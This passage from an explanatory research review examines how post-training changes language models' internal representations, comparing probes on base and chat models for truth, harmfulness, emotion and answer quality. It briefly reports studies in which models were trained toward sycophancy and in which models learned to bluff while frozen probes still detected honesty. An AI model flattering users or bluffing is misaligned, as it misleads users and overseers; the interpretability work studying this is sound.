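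However, a small overall change can have a large effect, depending on where in the model it occurs. The smallest change in the table, 0.03%, raised the Qwen model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 43.5% to 49.7%.

The preference updates were also concentrated in relatively few directions. Qi and colleagues report stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share most of a matrix's strength. For the models in the table, it was about 140 to 180 for the weights but only 20 to 27 for the preference or PPO update. As a rough estimate from these figures for a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the strongest direction in Mistral's DPO update would be about 9% as strong as a typical direction in the original weights. For Llama 3's PPO update, it would be about 1.4%. These are modest changes to any one matrix, but a model has hundreds of matrices, and the effects can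 add up.

Qi and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to examine what kind of change took place. This technique treats a weight matrix as a set of routes. Each route detects one pattern in the input, multiplies it by a strength called a singular value, and produces one pattern in the output.

Post-training left the strengths almost unchanged. In every step after SFT, the largest change in a matrix's strengths averaged less than 0.04% of its largest strength. The rest of the update mixed existing routes, so that an input pattern led to a different output, or brought in patterns the matrix had not used before. To see which part mattered, Qi and colleagues took 25 steps that had improved the benchmark average by at least a point and rebuilt each trained model without the changes in strength. In 24 of them, the rebuilt model scored within 4.3 points of the full one. The exception,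 a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, lost 20.3 points.

Rerouting can blur categories as well as move them. Suppose a matrix has two routes with strengths 5 and 1, and the difference between true and false sentences passes through the strong one. If training swaps the input patterns of the two routes, their strengths stay the same, but the gap between true and false sentences in the output shrinks to a fifth of its size. If other parts of the layer add as much scatter as before, the two categories will overlap more.

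Qi and colleagues did not measure hidden states, and they tested behaviour only on mathematics. Several of the general chat models scored so low on those benchmarks that their scores provide little information. OLMo 2 7B, for example, reached 11.3% after DPO. The results are good evidence that preference training changes the weights only slightly, but they can't establish that its effect on a particular category is small.

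### Effective rank

Hidden states are closer to the question. The simplest way to measure them without choosing a category is to count how many dimensions they use. For a large collection of texts, the hidden states vary more along some axes than others. If p_i is the share of the total variance along axis i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The effective rank is 4 when four axes have equal variance, and 1.18 when one axis has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each.

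Li and colleagues computed effective rank for the last token's hidden state at the top layer, using successive checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, an 8B chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR. The rise during DPO is evidence against the idea that preference training works by reducing the number of dimensions hidden states occupy.

One proposed explanation for the rise is that the DPO loss has the same mathematical form as a contrastive loss, which trains a network to tell a positive example from a negative one. In image models, contrastive training tends to increase the number of dimensions in use, as the network learns more features that distinguish the examples. But DPO needs features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. These might include tone or length, but not necessarily truth or political camp.

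The finding comes from a single training recipe whose preference stage used no reinforcement learning, so it can't rule out a collapse under PPO with a learned reward model. The fall came in the stage that did use reinforcement learning, but that stage based its rewards on checkable answers, not human preferences.

Effective rank also has no fixed relationship to how well categories separate. Suppose a hidden state has four independent axes and only the first distinguishes two equally common classes. The class averages on that axis are −2 and +2, and the standard deviation within each class is 1, so the total variance along the axis is 2² + 1² = 5. The other three axes have a variance of 1 each.

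| Change | Variance along the four axes | Effective rank | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2.93 | 97.7% |
| Class averages move out to ±3 | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 2.21 | 99.9% |
| Class averages move in to ±0.5 | 1.25, 1, 1, 1 | 3.98 | 69.1% |
| Scatter on the first axis grows fourfold | 20, 1, 1, 1 | 1.70 | 69.1% |
| The other three axes shrink | 5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.32 | 97.7% |

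The effective rank falls when the classes move apart, even though they become easier to separate, because the first axis takes a larger share of the variance. It rises when they move together, because the variance is more even. In the last two rows, the effective rank falls with quite different effects on accuracy. Both the rise that Li and colleagues found during DPO and the fall during RLVR are therefore compatible with sharper categories, blurred ones or no change.

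Their results from pretraining confirm that a lower effective rank need not mean a worse model. Across snapshots of six models from the Pythia and OLMo 2 families, accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was higher when effective rank was lower, with correlations from −0.62 to −0.89. These correlations don't show that the lower rank caused the higher accuracy, because both also changed with the amount of training.

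An intervention in the same paper explains why effective rank can miss changes in a category. When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance axes from the top layer of OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on SciQ fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 15.5%. The model evidently relies on many low-variance axes. Each adds little to the effective rank, so a category that depends on a few of them could become easier or harder to distinguish with little effect on the total.

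### Which concepts and layers change most

Three more studies looked at where in the model the change occurs. In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions of each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3). They used a benchmark of 20,439 prompts labeled for safety and for the concepts involved, and examined 18 of those concepts in detail.

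Their main measure, torsion, describes how hidden states rotate between layers. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they computed a table of how every dimension in one layer varies with every dimension in the next, then measured the size of the part that corresponds to rotation. If torsion changes after preference training, the hidden states now rotate by a different amount between layers.

Preference training changed torsion more for normative concepts, such as justice, than for factual ones, with average shifts of 1.74 and 1.47, a difference of about 18%. However, the concept with the largest shift was war, which the benchmark classes as factual, so the averages don't clearly show that preference training affects values more than facts. Saha and colleagues suggest that torsion reflects how relevant a concept is to preference training, whatever its label, but this is hard to test with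 only 18 concepts.

They also found that torsion changed more on safe prompts than on unsafe ones in all four models. In OLMo 2, the shift was 0.0059 on safe prompts and 0.0042 on unsafe ones. These figures are evidently on a different scale from the averages for concepts. Preference training therefore does more than add a reaction to harmful requests. All the shifts by prompt were less than 1% of the torsion already present.

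The study reports an AUC of 0.89 for using torsion to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. It gives no matching figures from before and after training, so the result does not show whether preference training keeps these categories apart. A larger shift for justice than for a factual concept also does not show whether justice became harder to distinguish, since its hidden states could have rotated together or drifted into those for neighbouring concepts.

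Torsion changed most at layers 29 and 30 in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, at about layer 20 in Llama 3.1, and at about layer 14 in Mistral. The Llama figure is a poor summary because the layer with the largest change varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 13 layers.

*SPINAL* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a more uniform result. In DPO-trained models from five families, the largest changes were in roughly the last ten layers, where blurring would be expected if the argument from similar replies is right. One of the paper's two measures converts each layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. These probabilities changed less from layer to layer near the end of the trained models, which supports the idea that DPO makes the model settle on its next word more smoothly.

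Their other measure is an exponent, α, for how quickly variation falls off from the strongest axis to the weakest. It rose after DPO, which they interpret as the hidden states concentrating on fewer axes. But the paper defines α in two incompatible ways, so a higher value means more concentration under one definition and less under the other. Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose during DPO, which would fit the second definition but be in tension with the first. The evidence for where the change occurs is therefore stronger than the evidence for whether variation becomes more or less concentrated.

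The direction may also depend on the model's history. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on a well-known human preference dataset. They describe the training as supervised fine-tuning, so the study is only indirect evidence about preference training. At each snapshot, they treated the hidden states as a cloud of points and gradually increased the distance at which two points count as connected. Persistent homology records the distances at which separate clusters join and loops appear or close.

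Most of the change came early in training. By one measure of how the clusters join, the clouds became more compressed in the three base models and less so in Phi-3, the only model that had already had instruction tuning. The base models' hidden states also changed while their refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at about 2–3%, although their next-token probabilities did shift. Malhotra and colleagues used only harmful prompts in their main analysis, so the compression they found is within one class. The distance between harmful and harmless prompts could have grown or shrunk.

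## Probing released models before and after post-training

To test directly how post-training affects a particular category, researchers train the same kind of probe on a base model and on the chat model its developer made from it, then compare the scores. The effect can't be determined from the size of the weight update or the overall shape of the hidden states. Researchers have run this test for truth, harmfulness, emotion and answer quality. In most of these comparisons, probes identify the categories about as well in the chat model as in the base model. Harmful requests become slightly easier to identify, and emotions may become slightly harder.

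### True and false statements

Du and colleagues studied how truth is represented in Llama 3.1 8B, its Instruct version and the SFT version from the Tülu 3 project. They used six sets of simple statements, with each set covering a different subject. Each statement followed four labeled examples, two true and two false, which prompted the model to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". They recorded the hidden state at the last token, at the layer where their patching experiments had found the most information about truth.

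Their probe was a difference-of-means direction. For each test, they computed it from five of the collections and applied it to the sixth, which covered a new subject, so a probe that detected vocabulary instead of truth would fail.

| Statements | Base, own probe | Tülu SFT, own probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, frozen base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06% | 84.50% | 94.65% | 95.91% |
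| Spanish–English translations | 97.16% | 98.45% | 95.18% | 98.94% |
| Inventors | 92.72% | 91.96% | 88.73% | 92.18% |
| Classes of animals | 97.20% | 96.01% | 98.75% | 96.46% |
| Symbols of elements | 92.02% | 94.87% | 96.18% | 95.13% |
| General facts | 77.05% | 77.58% | 82.47% | 80.86% |

A probe refitted to each model is more accurate on the Instruct model for four collections and less accurate for two. Average accuracy rises from 89.5% to 92.7%, mostly because of the cities collection. The other five gain about one point on average. If post-training generally made true and false statements harder to tell apart, accuracy should fall.

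The two drops look less serious when the base model's probe is applied, unchanged, to the Instruct model's hidden states. On translations, the refitted probe lost two points, but this frozen probe scored 98.94%, higher than on the base model. On inventors, the refitted probe lost four points and the frozen probe only half a point. In both cases, the Instruct model still separated true from false, and the refitted probe missed some of that separation. This can happen because a direction averaged over five subjects only estimates the best direction for a sixth. A refitted probe's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a linear probe could find, and it can fall without the model losing any separation.

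The rises also call for caution. Du and colleagues report accuracy, not AUC, so the jump on cities could partly reflect a shift of both classes relative to the cutoff. The prompt also makes truth easier to detect, because it asks for a verdict and the probe reads the hidden state just before the model gives one. The Instruct model may simply be better at this exercise. The experiment doesn't test whether truth stays as easy to read while the model writes a friendly reply about something else.

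Adding the base model's truth direction to the Instruct model's hidden states changed the Instruct model's verdicts about as much as adding its own truth direction did. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete reversal), the effect ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across the six collections for the base direction, and from 0.62 to 0.88 for the Instruct direction.

Du and colleagues also used their swaps of single hidden states between true and false sentences to map where each model stores factual information. The maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven collections. One collection came from the data used to train the Tülu SFT model, so the result also covers facts included in supervised fine-tuning.

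Hidden states moved from the base model into the post-trained models almost always worked, but those moved the other way often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the base model's way of representing these facts and added something the base model can't use.

### Harmful requests and refusals

The results for refusals were very different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its average hidden state over 128 harmless prompts from its average over 128 harmful ones. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and Instruct models. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's hidden states on harmless prompts made the Instruct model refuse 8% of them, compared with 98% for the Tülu SFT model's direction and 100% for the Instruct model's own.

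The experiment measures what makes a model refuse, not how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so the result may not mean that the category moved. The base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, which left little refusal for any direction to control. Du and colleagues also chose the layer and token where the direction had the most effect in each model, and directions from different places in the network can differ for reasons unrelated to training. The harmful and harmless prompts came from separate collections, so each direction also includes any other differences between the collections.

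*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested the distinction itself on the same Llama pair and three Qwen2.5 pairs. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. For example, one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos held out whole types of prompt for testing and chose the layer without using them. The scores below are AUCs, and the last column gives the angle between the base and chat models' directions from safe to unsafe.

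| Base model | Base, own probe | Chat, frozen base probe | Chat, own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The refitted probe does better on the chat model in all four families, by 0.016 to 0.052. Gains this close to the top of the scale are larger than they look. If the probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow bell curves with equal spread, the gap between the two groups grew relative to that spread by about 10% in the first and last families, 22% in Llama, and 30% in Qwen2.5 14B. The agreement across families matters more than any single figure, because there were only 450 prompts and the eight rounds of testing shared most of their training data.

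Llama 3.1 8B is the model both studies examined. An angle of 24.2° is a cosine of about 0.91, and the base model's probe works slightly better on the chat model than on the base model. The most natural reading is that post-training gave Llama a new mechanism for refusing and left the underlying distinction roughly where it was. But the studies used different prompts, tokens and layers, so this is an inference that neither study tested.

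Tsatsos repeated the comparison on 1,974 prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, without retraining the probes on it. About two thirds of these prompts sound harmful but are benign, and the rest are toxic. Refitted probes' scores rose by between 0.031 and 0.113 in three families and fell from 0.747 to 0.735 in Qwen2.5-Math. But the frozen base probe scored 0.763 on that chat model, so this fall has the same explanation as the falls for translations and inventors.

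The probes respond to harmful-sounding wording as well as to actual harm. A classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench, where the Llama base probe scored only 0.03 higher. At their default cutoff, the base probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. The distinction that post-training preserved or sharpened is therefore partly about whether a prompt is harmful and partly about whether it sounds harmful.

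### Gains without preference training

Tsatsos's second set of models is evidence that refusal training doesn't fully explain the better scores on harmful requests. For each of the four base models, he also tested a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples prepared with its R1 model. These reasoning models had no reinforcement learning stage.

Refitted probes for harmful requests also improved on all four, by 0.003 to 0.026. In the 32B family, the probe scored 0.958 on the reasoning model and 0.948 on the chat model. So harmfulness can become easier for probes to detect after supervised fine-tuning alone.

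The direction from safe to unsafe also turned by 30° to 35° in the reasoning models, at least as much as in most of the chat models. To see whether that was unusual, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than average. These turned by similar amounts. Heavy fine-tuning appears to rotate most directions about this much, so the rotation needn't mean that training affected the representation of harmfulness in particular.

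Rotation also degrades a frozen probe less than one might expect. If the classes are round clouds with equal spread, a probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the available separation after a 30° turn. The frozen probes kept 88% to 98% in the reasoning models and 88% to 99% in the chat models. Only movement along a probe's own direction affects its output, so part of a rotation can leave the output unchanged.

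Tsatsos reviews other tools built on base models, which have a similar record. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on base models and applied them to chat models. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. When the researchers replaced the hidden states of Mistral 7B's chat version with reconstructions from the base model's dictionary, the model kept 98.85% of its performance at predicting the next token, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat version itself. The method worked poorly on an early Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. In 2026, Galichin and colleagues found that base dictionaries reconstructed chat models' hidden states 7% to 8% worse across Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They also found that the shared features stayed relevant but became active in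 different patterns.

These results make it unlikely that post-training replaces the base model's representations wholesale. They are weaker evidence about any particular category, which could depend on the small part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct.

### Emotions

Emotion is a better test of neglect because raters have little reason to reward a model for telling grief from loathing in a passage of text, even though they care whether its answer to a distressed user is kind. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

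Most earlier studies used texts with words like "devastated" or "furious", which a probe could learn to spot. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that imply one of eight emotions without naming it. In one, a table is laid for two, one plate is untouched, and a photograph stands beside an urn. Each emotion appears in three subject areas, so grief, for example, can follow a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship.

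Probes told emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly in all six models. The AUC was at least 0.999, too close to the ceiling to reveal a modest loss. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder:

| Model | Base, AUC | Chat, AUC | Change in gap relative to scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.954 | 0.933 | −11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.988 | 0.981 | −8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.989 | 0.987 | −3% |

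The last column uses the same bell-curve assumption as before, but it is rougher here because each AUC summarises eight classes. Keeman describes the encoding of emotion as preserved, which is fair if judged by AUC. But the two larger falls in the gap are about the size of the smaller gains for harmful requests, so it would be inconsistent to take those gains seriously and dismiss these falls.

The better reason for doubt is that there are only 12 scenes per emotion, and the margins of error overlap. In the 1B pair, they run from 0.941 to 0.967 for the base model and from 0.904 to 0.963 for the chat model. If post-training had no effect, the score would still fall in all three pairs one time in eight. Each score is also the highest from any of the model's layers, so both the base and chat scores partly reflect luck.

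Another of Keeman's tests gave a similar result. Probes trained on texts with emotion words and applied to the scenes without them did worse in every chat model than in its base model. The AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.809 in the 1B pair, from 0.927 to 0.925 in the 8B pair and from 0.943 to 0.921 in Gemma. (Another table in the paper gives 0.917 and 0.904 for the 8B pair, a larger fall.) This isn't independent confirmation, since the scenes are the same. But with this result, emotion is the only category here for which refitted probes suggest blurring in every model tested. A few hundred more scenes would show whether the blurring is real.

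### Preferred and rejected answers

Until a few years ago, most work of this kind was about truth. In 2024, von Rütte and colleagues extended it to appropriateness, humour, creativity and quality, and found that the probes that best detected a concept were not always the best for steering a model towards it.

Quality is a special case among these categories because preference training rewards the answers that raters judge to be better. If training sharpens whatever it rewards, the difference between good and bad answers should become clearer. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, tested this on three collections of answer pairs with one answer marked as better. They trained probes to pick the preferred answer from hidden states, first in the pretrained model and then in the version released after preference training.

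| Collection | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58.2% → 57.7% | 61.5% → 61.0% | 57.7% → 59.4% |
| Nectar | 77.7% → 79.4% | 79.0% → 80.4% | 75.3% → 76.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.6% → 62.8% | 60.2% → 62.3% | 62.1% → 60.0% |

Six scores rise and three fall, for an average gain of about half a point. The margins of error are between 1.5 and 4 points, so none of the changes can be distinguished from noise. Galatolo and Beloucif write that Llama 3.2 scored slightly higher before preference training and the other two families slightly higher after it, but their figures for Llama 3.2 3B are higher after training on two of the three collections.

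Noisy labels may hide some improvement. Annotators of HH-RLHF agree with one another only about 63% of the time, so a probe that scores 61% has almost no room to improve. Nectar leaves more room, and probe accuracy there rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points for all three models. But Nectar's preferred and rejected answers can differ in length, and the probe may be partly detecting that difference.

In the same study, Galatolo and Beloucif asked the tuned Qwen 3 0.6B to judge which Nectar answer was better. It was right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance, while a probe on its hidden states was right 76.3% of the time. Testing only the model's judgements would therefore have missed the difference between the answers that the probe found in its hidden states.

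### Distances between groups

Some of the boldest claims about gains and losses in separability come from measures other than probes, usually the distance between the average hidden states of two groups, which is a poor guide to separability on its own. Galatolo and Beloucif found that the averages for preferred and rejected answers were up to 40% further apart after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but probe accuracy hardly changed. Either the spread of hidden states within each group grew roughly in step with the gap along the directions useful to a probe, or much of the extra distance lies in directions that don't help a probe.

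Galatolo and Beloucif also examined PRISM, a collection of preferences from people of many cultural backgrounds. In the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, the averages for preferred and rejected answers were clearly distinct, but in the tuned version they were much closer together. They conclude that alignment erases the structure of preferences that differ from those used in training.

That would be the selective loss that the argument from preference data predicts. But the evidence for it is the distance between averages in plots of the hidden states, without probe accuracy from before and after post-training. If a 40% increase in that distance brought almost no gain in accuracy on the standard collections, a decrease on PRISM can't establish a loss, so "erased" is too strong. Selective loss is still a good hypothesis, and training the probes on PRISM at both stages would be an easy way to test it.

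Keeman's silhouette scores show that such measures can change very differently from probe scores. For grouping by emotion, the silhouette score rose from 0.044 to 0.091 in Llama 3 8B, fell from 0.089 to 0.038 in Gemma 2 9B, and barely moved in Llama 3.2 1B. The probe scores fell slightly in all three. Keeman reads the Llama 3 8B result as a reorganisation. Texts grouped mainly by whether they contained emotion words in the base model and mainly by emotion in the chat model, while Gemma shifted in the opposite direction.

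Keeman calls this part of the work exploratory, and none of his 48 tests of whether an emotion clusters across subjects survived correction for multiple testing. The scores do show that a category's silhouette can double or halve while a linear probe still detects the category about as well.

Moral categories show a similar mismatch. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models, including base and instruction-tuned versions. For each of ten categories in opposing pairs, such as care and harm, they averaged the hidden states of the most typical actions. The averages for care and harm pointed in similar directions in 18 of the 23 models. They interpret this as a failure to separate virtue from vice, yet a linear probe identified care and harm better than any other pair. Both categories concern people's welfare,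 so their averages can share a large component and still differ clearly along another direction.

Li, Teng and colleagues report that versions of the same model from before and after post-training generally had similar curves across layers, which is evidence against a large change but not a small one. In a more informative experiment, they trained four models with DPO on about 250,000 human judgements of everyday actions, and measured how closely similarities between hidden states matched similarities between the judgements. The models' answers quickly improved to between 69% and 78% correct, but the match between the two sets of similarities barely changed. In Qwen3 8B, it stayed within a range of 0.003 throughout training.

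Training the hidden states directly to match the human judgements raised the measure from about 0.06 to between 0.24 and 0.28, so the measure was able to change. DPO evidently taught the models new answers without reorganising this structure. But the starting value of 0.06 means that the hidden states hardly matched human judgements to begin with, so there was little for DPO to damage.

*Beyond Refusals* (Borah, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Alignment Quality Index, a measure of how well a model separates safe from unsafe content. The paper validates the index on four set-ups that all start from Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through preference training. Comparing them therefore can't show what changed between the base model and the chat model.

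The index also contains less than it appears to. It is a weighted sum of two standard measures of clustering:

AQI = λ / XBI + (1 − λ) · CHI

The Xie–Beni index (XBI) divides the scatter within clusters by the squared distance between their centres. The Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI) compares the scatter between clusters with the scatter within them. Suppose there are n texts in two equal classes, D is the distance between the class averages, and W is the sum of the texts' squared distances from their own class average. Then

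1 / XBI = nD² / W and CHI = (n − 2) / 4 · nD² / W

The two parts are the same quantity multiplied by different constants. With 1,000 texts, the second is about 250 times the first, so the index is close to a Fisher ratio calculated over all dimensions at once and scaled up by the number of texts. Like the silhouette score, it falls when hidden states vary more in ways unrelated to safety. Borah and colleagues also took safe prompts from a general knowledge test and unsafe ones from safety collections, so a high score might mean only that the model distinguishes exam questions from other text.

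### Do the categories that training rewards fare better?

If post-training sharpens useful distinctions and neglects the rest, differences in harmfulness and answer quality should become easier to detect, and differences in emotion harder. Converting every score into the gap between classes relative to their spread puts the probe results on one rough scale. The conversion assumes that the classes are normally distributed with equal spread and, for truth, that the cutoff is halfway between them.

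| Category | Does training reward the distinction? | Refitted probe, base to chat | Change in gap relative to scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests (XSTest) | Yes | Up in 4 of 4 models | +10% to +30% |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Yes, by design | Up in 6 of 9 comparisons | −18% to +22% |
| True and false statements | Partly | Up in 4 of 6 collections | −17% to +83% |
| Eight emotions | Probably little | Down in 3 of 3 models | −11% to −3% |

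The first and last rows fit the prediction, but the middle two are hard to reconcile with it. Answer quality shows no clear gain, although it is the most direct target of preference training. For truth, the gap between the results for cities and inventors is larger than the gap between the typical results for harmfulness and emotion, although raters have no obvious reason to care more about cities. Harmful requests also became easier to recognise in DeepSeek's reasoning models, which had no preference stage.

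Each row also comes from different texts, and mostly from different models, probes and layers. The emotion study and the harmfulness study share no model. A convincing test would measure rewarded and unrewarded categories in the same models, with the same method, starting from similar scores. Tsatsos's control labels provided most of what this test needs, but he used them to measure rotation, not whether probes for them got better or worse. Selective neglect is plausible, but the only evidence for it so far is one suggestive contrast.

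### What a comparison of endpoints can't separate

All these comparisons measure the combined effect of post-training, so they can't show which stage caused a loss. They can also miss a loss entirely if another stage produces a larger gain. Suppose supervised fine-tuning widens the gap between harmful and harmless requests by 30% and preference training then narrows it by 15%. The chat model's gap would still be about 10% wider than the base model's, which matches what Tsatsos found in two of his four model families.

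The intermediate models in these studies don't isolate the effect of preference training. On cities, Du and colleagues' probe accuracy rises from 81% in the base model to 85% in the Tülu SFT model and 95% in Meta's Instruct model. But the Tülu and Instruct models were trained separately from the same base, so the ten-point difference between them may not come from preference training. DeepSeek's reasoning models and the chat models were also trained separately from a shared base.

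Tsatsos also ran preliminary tests on models trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. Their hidden states were almost identical to the base model's, with cosines of 0.9998 or higher, and the base probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. He left them out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. The result shows that reinforcement learning can alter a model without making this category noticeably harder for a probe to detect, at least in one family of training runs that didn't use human preferences.

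The prompts in these studies may also favour the chat models. Tsatsos used plain text without a chat template, while Du and colleagues and Keeman used worked examples followed by a request for a one-word label. None of them measured truth, harmfulness or emotion at the point where a chat model begins an ordinary reply to a user. The argument from similar replies predicts blurring at that point, and *Represented but misread* found signs of it there for authorship. A category could therefore stay distinct in every test described here and still be less clear at that position, which matters most for what the model writes next.

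## Following single training stages: supervised, preference and reinforcement

Researchers test which stage of post-training causes a change inside a model by training copies of one model with different methods, or by comparing snapshots that a developer saved between stages. In most of these experiments, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alters a model's internals more than preference training or reinforcement learning does. It is less clear whether the method itself causes this difference or whether the SFT runs changed the models more overall.

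### SFT and DPO from the same base model

Wang and colleagues trained copies of the base Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of one of two behaviours: repetition, in which a model gets stuck producing the same words, and sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each behaviour, they trained copies in both directions using SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. They label the preference runs "reward optimisation", but these runs all used DPO, so the study contains no reinforcement learning.

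Wang and colleagues examined neurons, the intermediate units inside each layer, instead of hidden states. They used a classifier to pick out the neurons most closely associated with each behaviour, and in the base model they found 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. They then found the axes along which those neurons varied most, and called the space spanned by these axes a chart. The overlap between two charts is the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 1 if the charts are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

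They also computed a Fisher ratio within each trained copy's own chart, which makes the ratio comparable to a refitted probe. In the table, the behaviour score for repetition is the rate of repeated character sequences, and the score for sycophancy is the preference for sycophantic answers.

| Behaviour | Training | Behaviour score | Overlap with base | Fisher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | SFT, more | 0.72 | 0.69 | 76.5 |
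| Repetition | SFT, less | 0.37 | 0.71 | 63.8 |
| Repetition | DPO, more | 0.40 | 0.96 | 67.2 |
| Repetition | DPO, less | 0.43 | 0.92 | 66.5 |
| Repetition | SFT then DPO, more | 0.94 | 0.60 | 81.5 |
| Repetition | SFT then DPO, less | 0.56 | 0.60 | 57.8 |
| Sycophancy | SFT, more | 0.65 | 0.77 | 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | SFT, less | 0.33 | 0.80 | 17.7 |
| Sycophancy | DPO, more | 0.47 | 0.94 | 13.9 |
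| Sycophancy | DPO, less | 0.44 | 0.94 | 13.9 |
| Sycophancy | SFT then DPO, more | 0.67 | 0.72 | 10.4 |
| Sycophancy | SFT then DPO, less | 0.30 | 0.70 | 15.8 |

The average overlap with the base model is 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a model's internal structure, while reward optimisation mostly keeps the structure and changes how the model uses it.

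A low overlap means only that the chart has moved. The Fisher ratios are a better guide to whether the categories have blurred, and they show no general loss from SFT. For sycophancy, the ratio is 11.0 after SFT towards the behaviour, 13.9 after each DPO run and 17.7 after SFT away from the behaviour. If the scores are normally distributed, these ratios correspond to accuracies of about 95%, 97% and 98%. Whether SFT made sycophantic and truthful answers easier or harder to tell apart evidently depended on what it taught. For repetition, the ratio is higher after SFT towards the behaviour than after SFT away from it, but all the repetition ratios correspond to accuracies above 99.9%.

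The base model's chart is still a good place to look for these behaviours, even after SFT, so "rewrite" may also be too strong a word. Wang and colleagues projected each trained copy's neurons onto that chart and measured how much of the separation between classes remained. After SFT, the Fisher ratio in the base model's chart was 81% to 97% of the ratio in the copy's own chart. After DPO alone, it was 99% to 110%. The figure can exceed 100% because each chart follows the largest variation, which isn't always the variation that separates the classes.

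### How much did DPO change?

The DPO runs that started from the base model are a weak test because they hardly changed its behaviour, so one would expect them to hardly change its neurons either. After SFT, the copies trained towards and away from sycophancy differed by 0.32 on the behaviour score, but after DPO they differed by only 0.04. For repetition, the copy that DPO trained to repeat itself did so slightly less than the copy it trained to stop.

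Even the small movement that Wang and colleagues measured after DPO may be mostly noise. Six steps into the sycophancy runs, the two DPO copies still assigned the same probability (0.3550) to sycophantic answers, although they were being trained in opposite directions. Their overlap with the base model had already dropped to 0.95 by then, and after 60 steps it was 0.94.

Part of the movement attributed to SFT may also come from the choice of neurons. The published distances imply that the repetition charts have 22 to 25 dimensions, but the paper counts only 26 distinct neurons across all those runs. Two 24-dimensional charts in a 26-dimensional space must share at least 22 dimensions, so their overlap can't be lower than 0.92, yet the paper reports 0.69 after SFT. Most likely, the count is wrong and the classifier picked different neurons in different copies. Classifiers of this kind choose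 almost arbitrarily among neurons that carry the same information, so a new choice would lower the overlap even if the model had changed very little.

The runs that applied DPO after SFT are more informative and closer to how developers train chat models. In these runs, DPO reduced the overlap with the base model by a further 0.05 to 0.11, so it doesn't always preserve the structure. The gap between the classes, relative to the scatter within them, shrank by 3% to 6% in three of the four settings and grew by 3% in the other. This is the most direct measurement so far of what preference training adds to SFT, and it suggests slight blurring at most. The tables give no margins of error, so the blurring may not be real.

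One of these runs also shows that a model's outputs can change greatly while its internal separation of two categories barely falls. When DPO followed SFT towards sycophancy, the model's perplexity on truthful answers rose from 12 to 1,485. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives each token, so that probability fell from about 9% to less than 0.1%. Yet the Fisher ratio between truthful and sycophantic answers fell only from 11.0 to 10.4. This result calls for some caution because Wang and colleagues averaged the neurons' activations over the answers' own tokens, where the wording makes the difference easy to detect.

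*Honesty Is a Race*, the study of bluffing, reports a similar split between outputs and hidden states. The models' honest outputs collapsed as they learned to bluff, so the outputs alone would have suggested that the distinction was gone. But in the harder of the study's settings, a frozen probe still ranked the cases well, with an AUC between 0.895 and 0.953.

### Harmfulness across the stages of Olmo 3

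Wang and colleagues trained their copies to show a single behaviour, whereas chat models receive broad training. Olmo 3 allows a more realistic test because the Allen Institute released snapshots from before and after each stage of a full post-training run.

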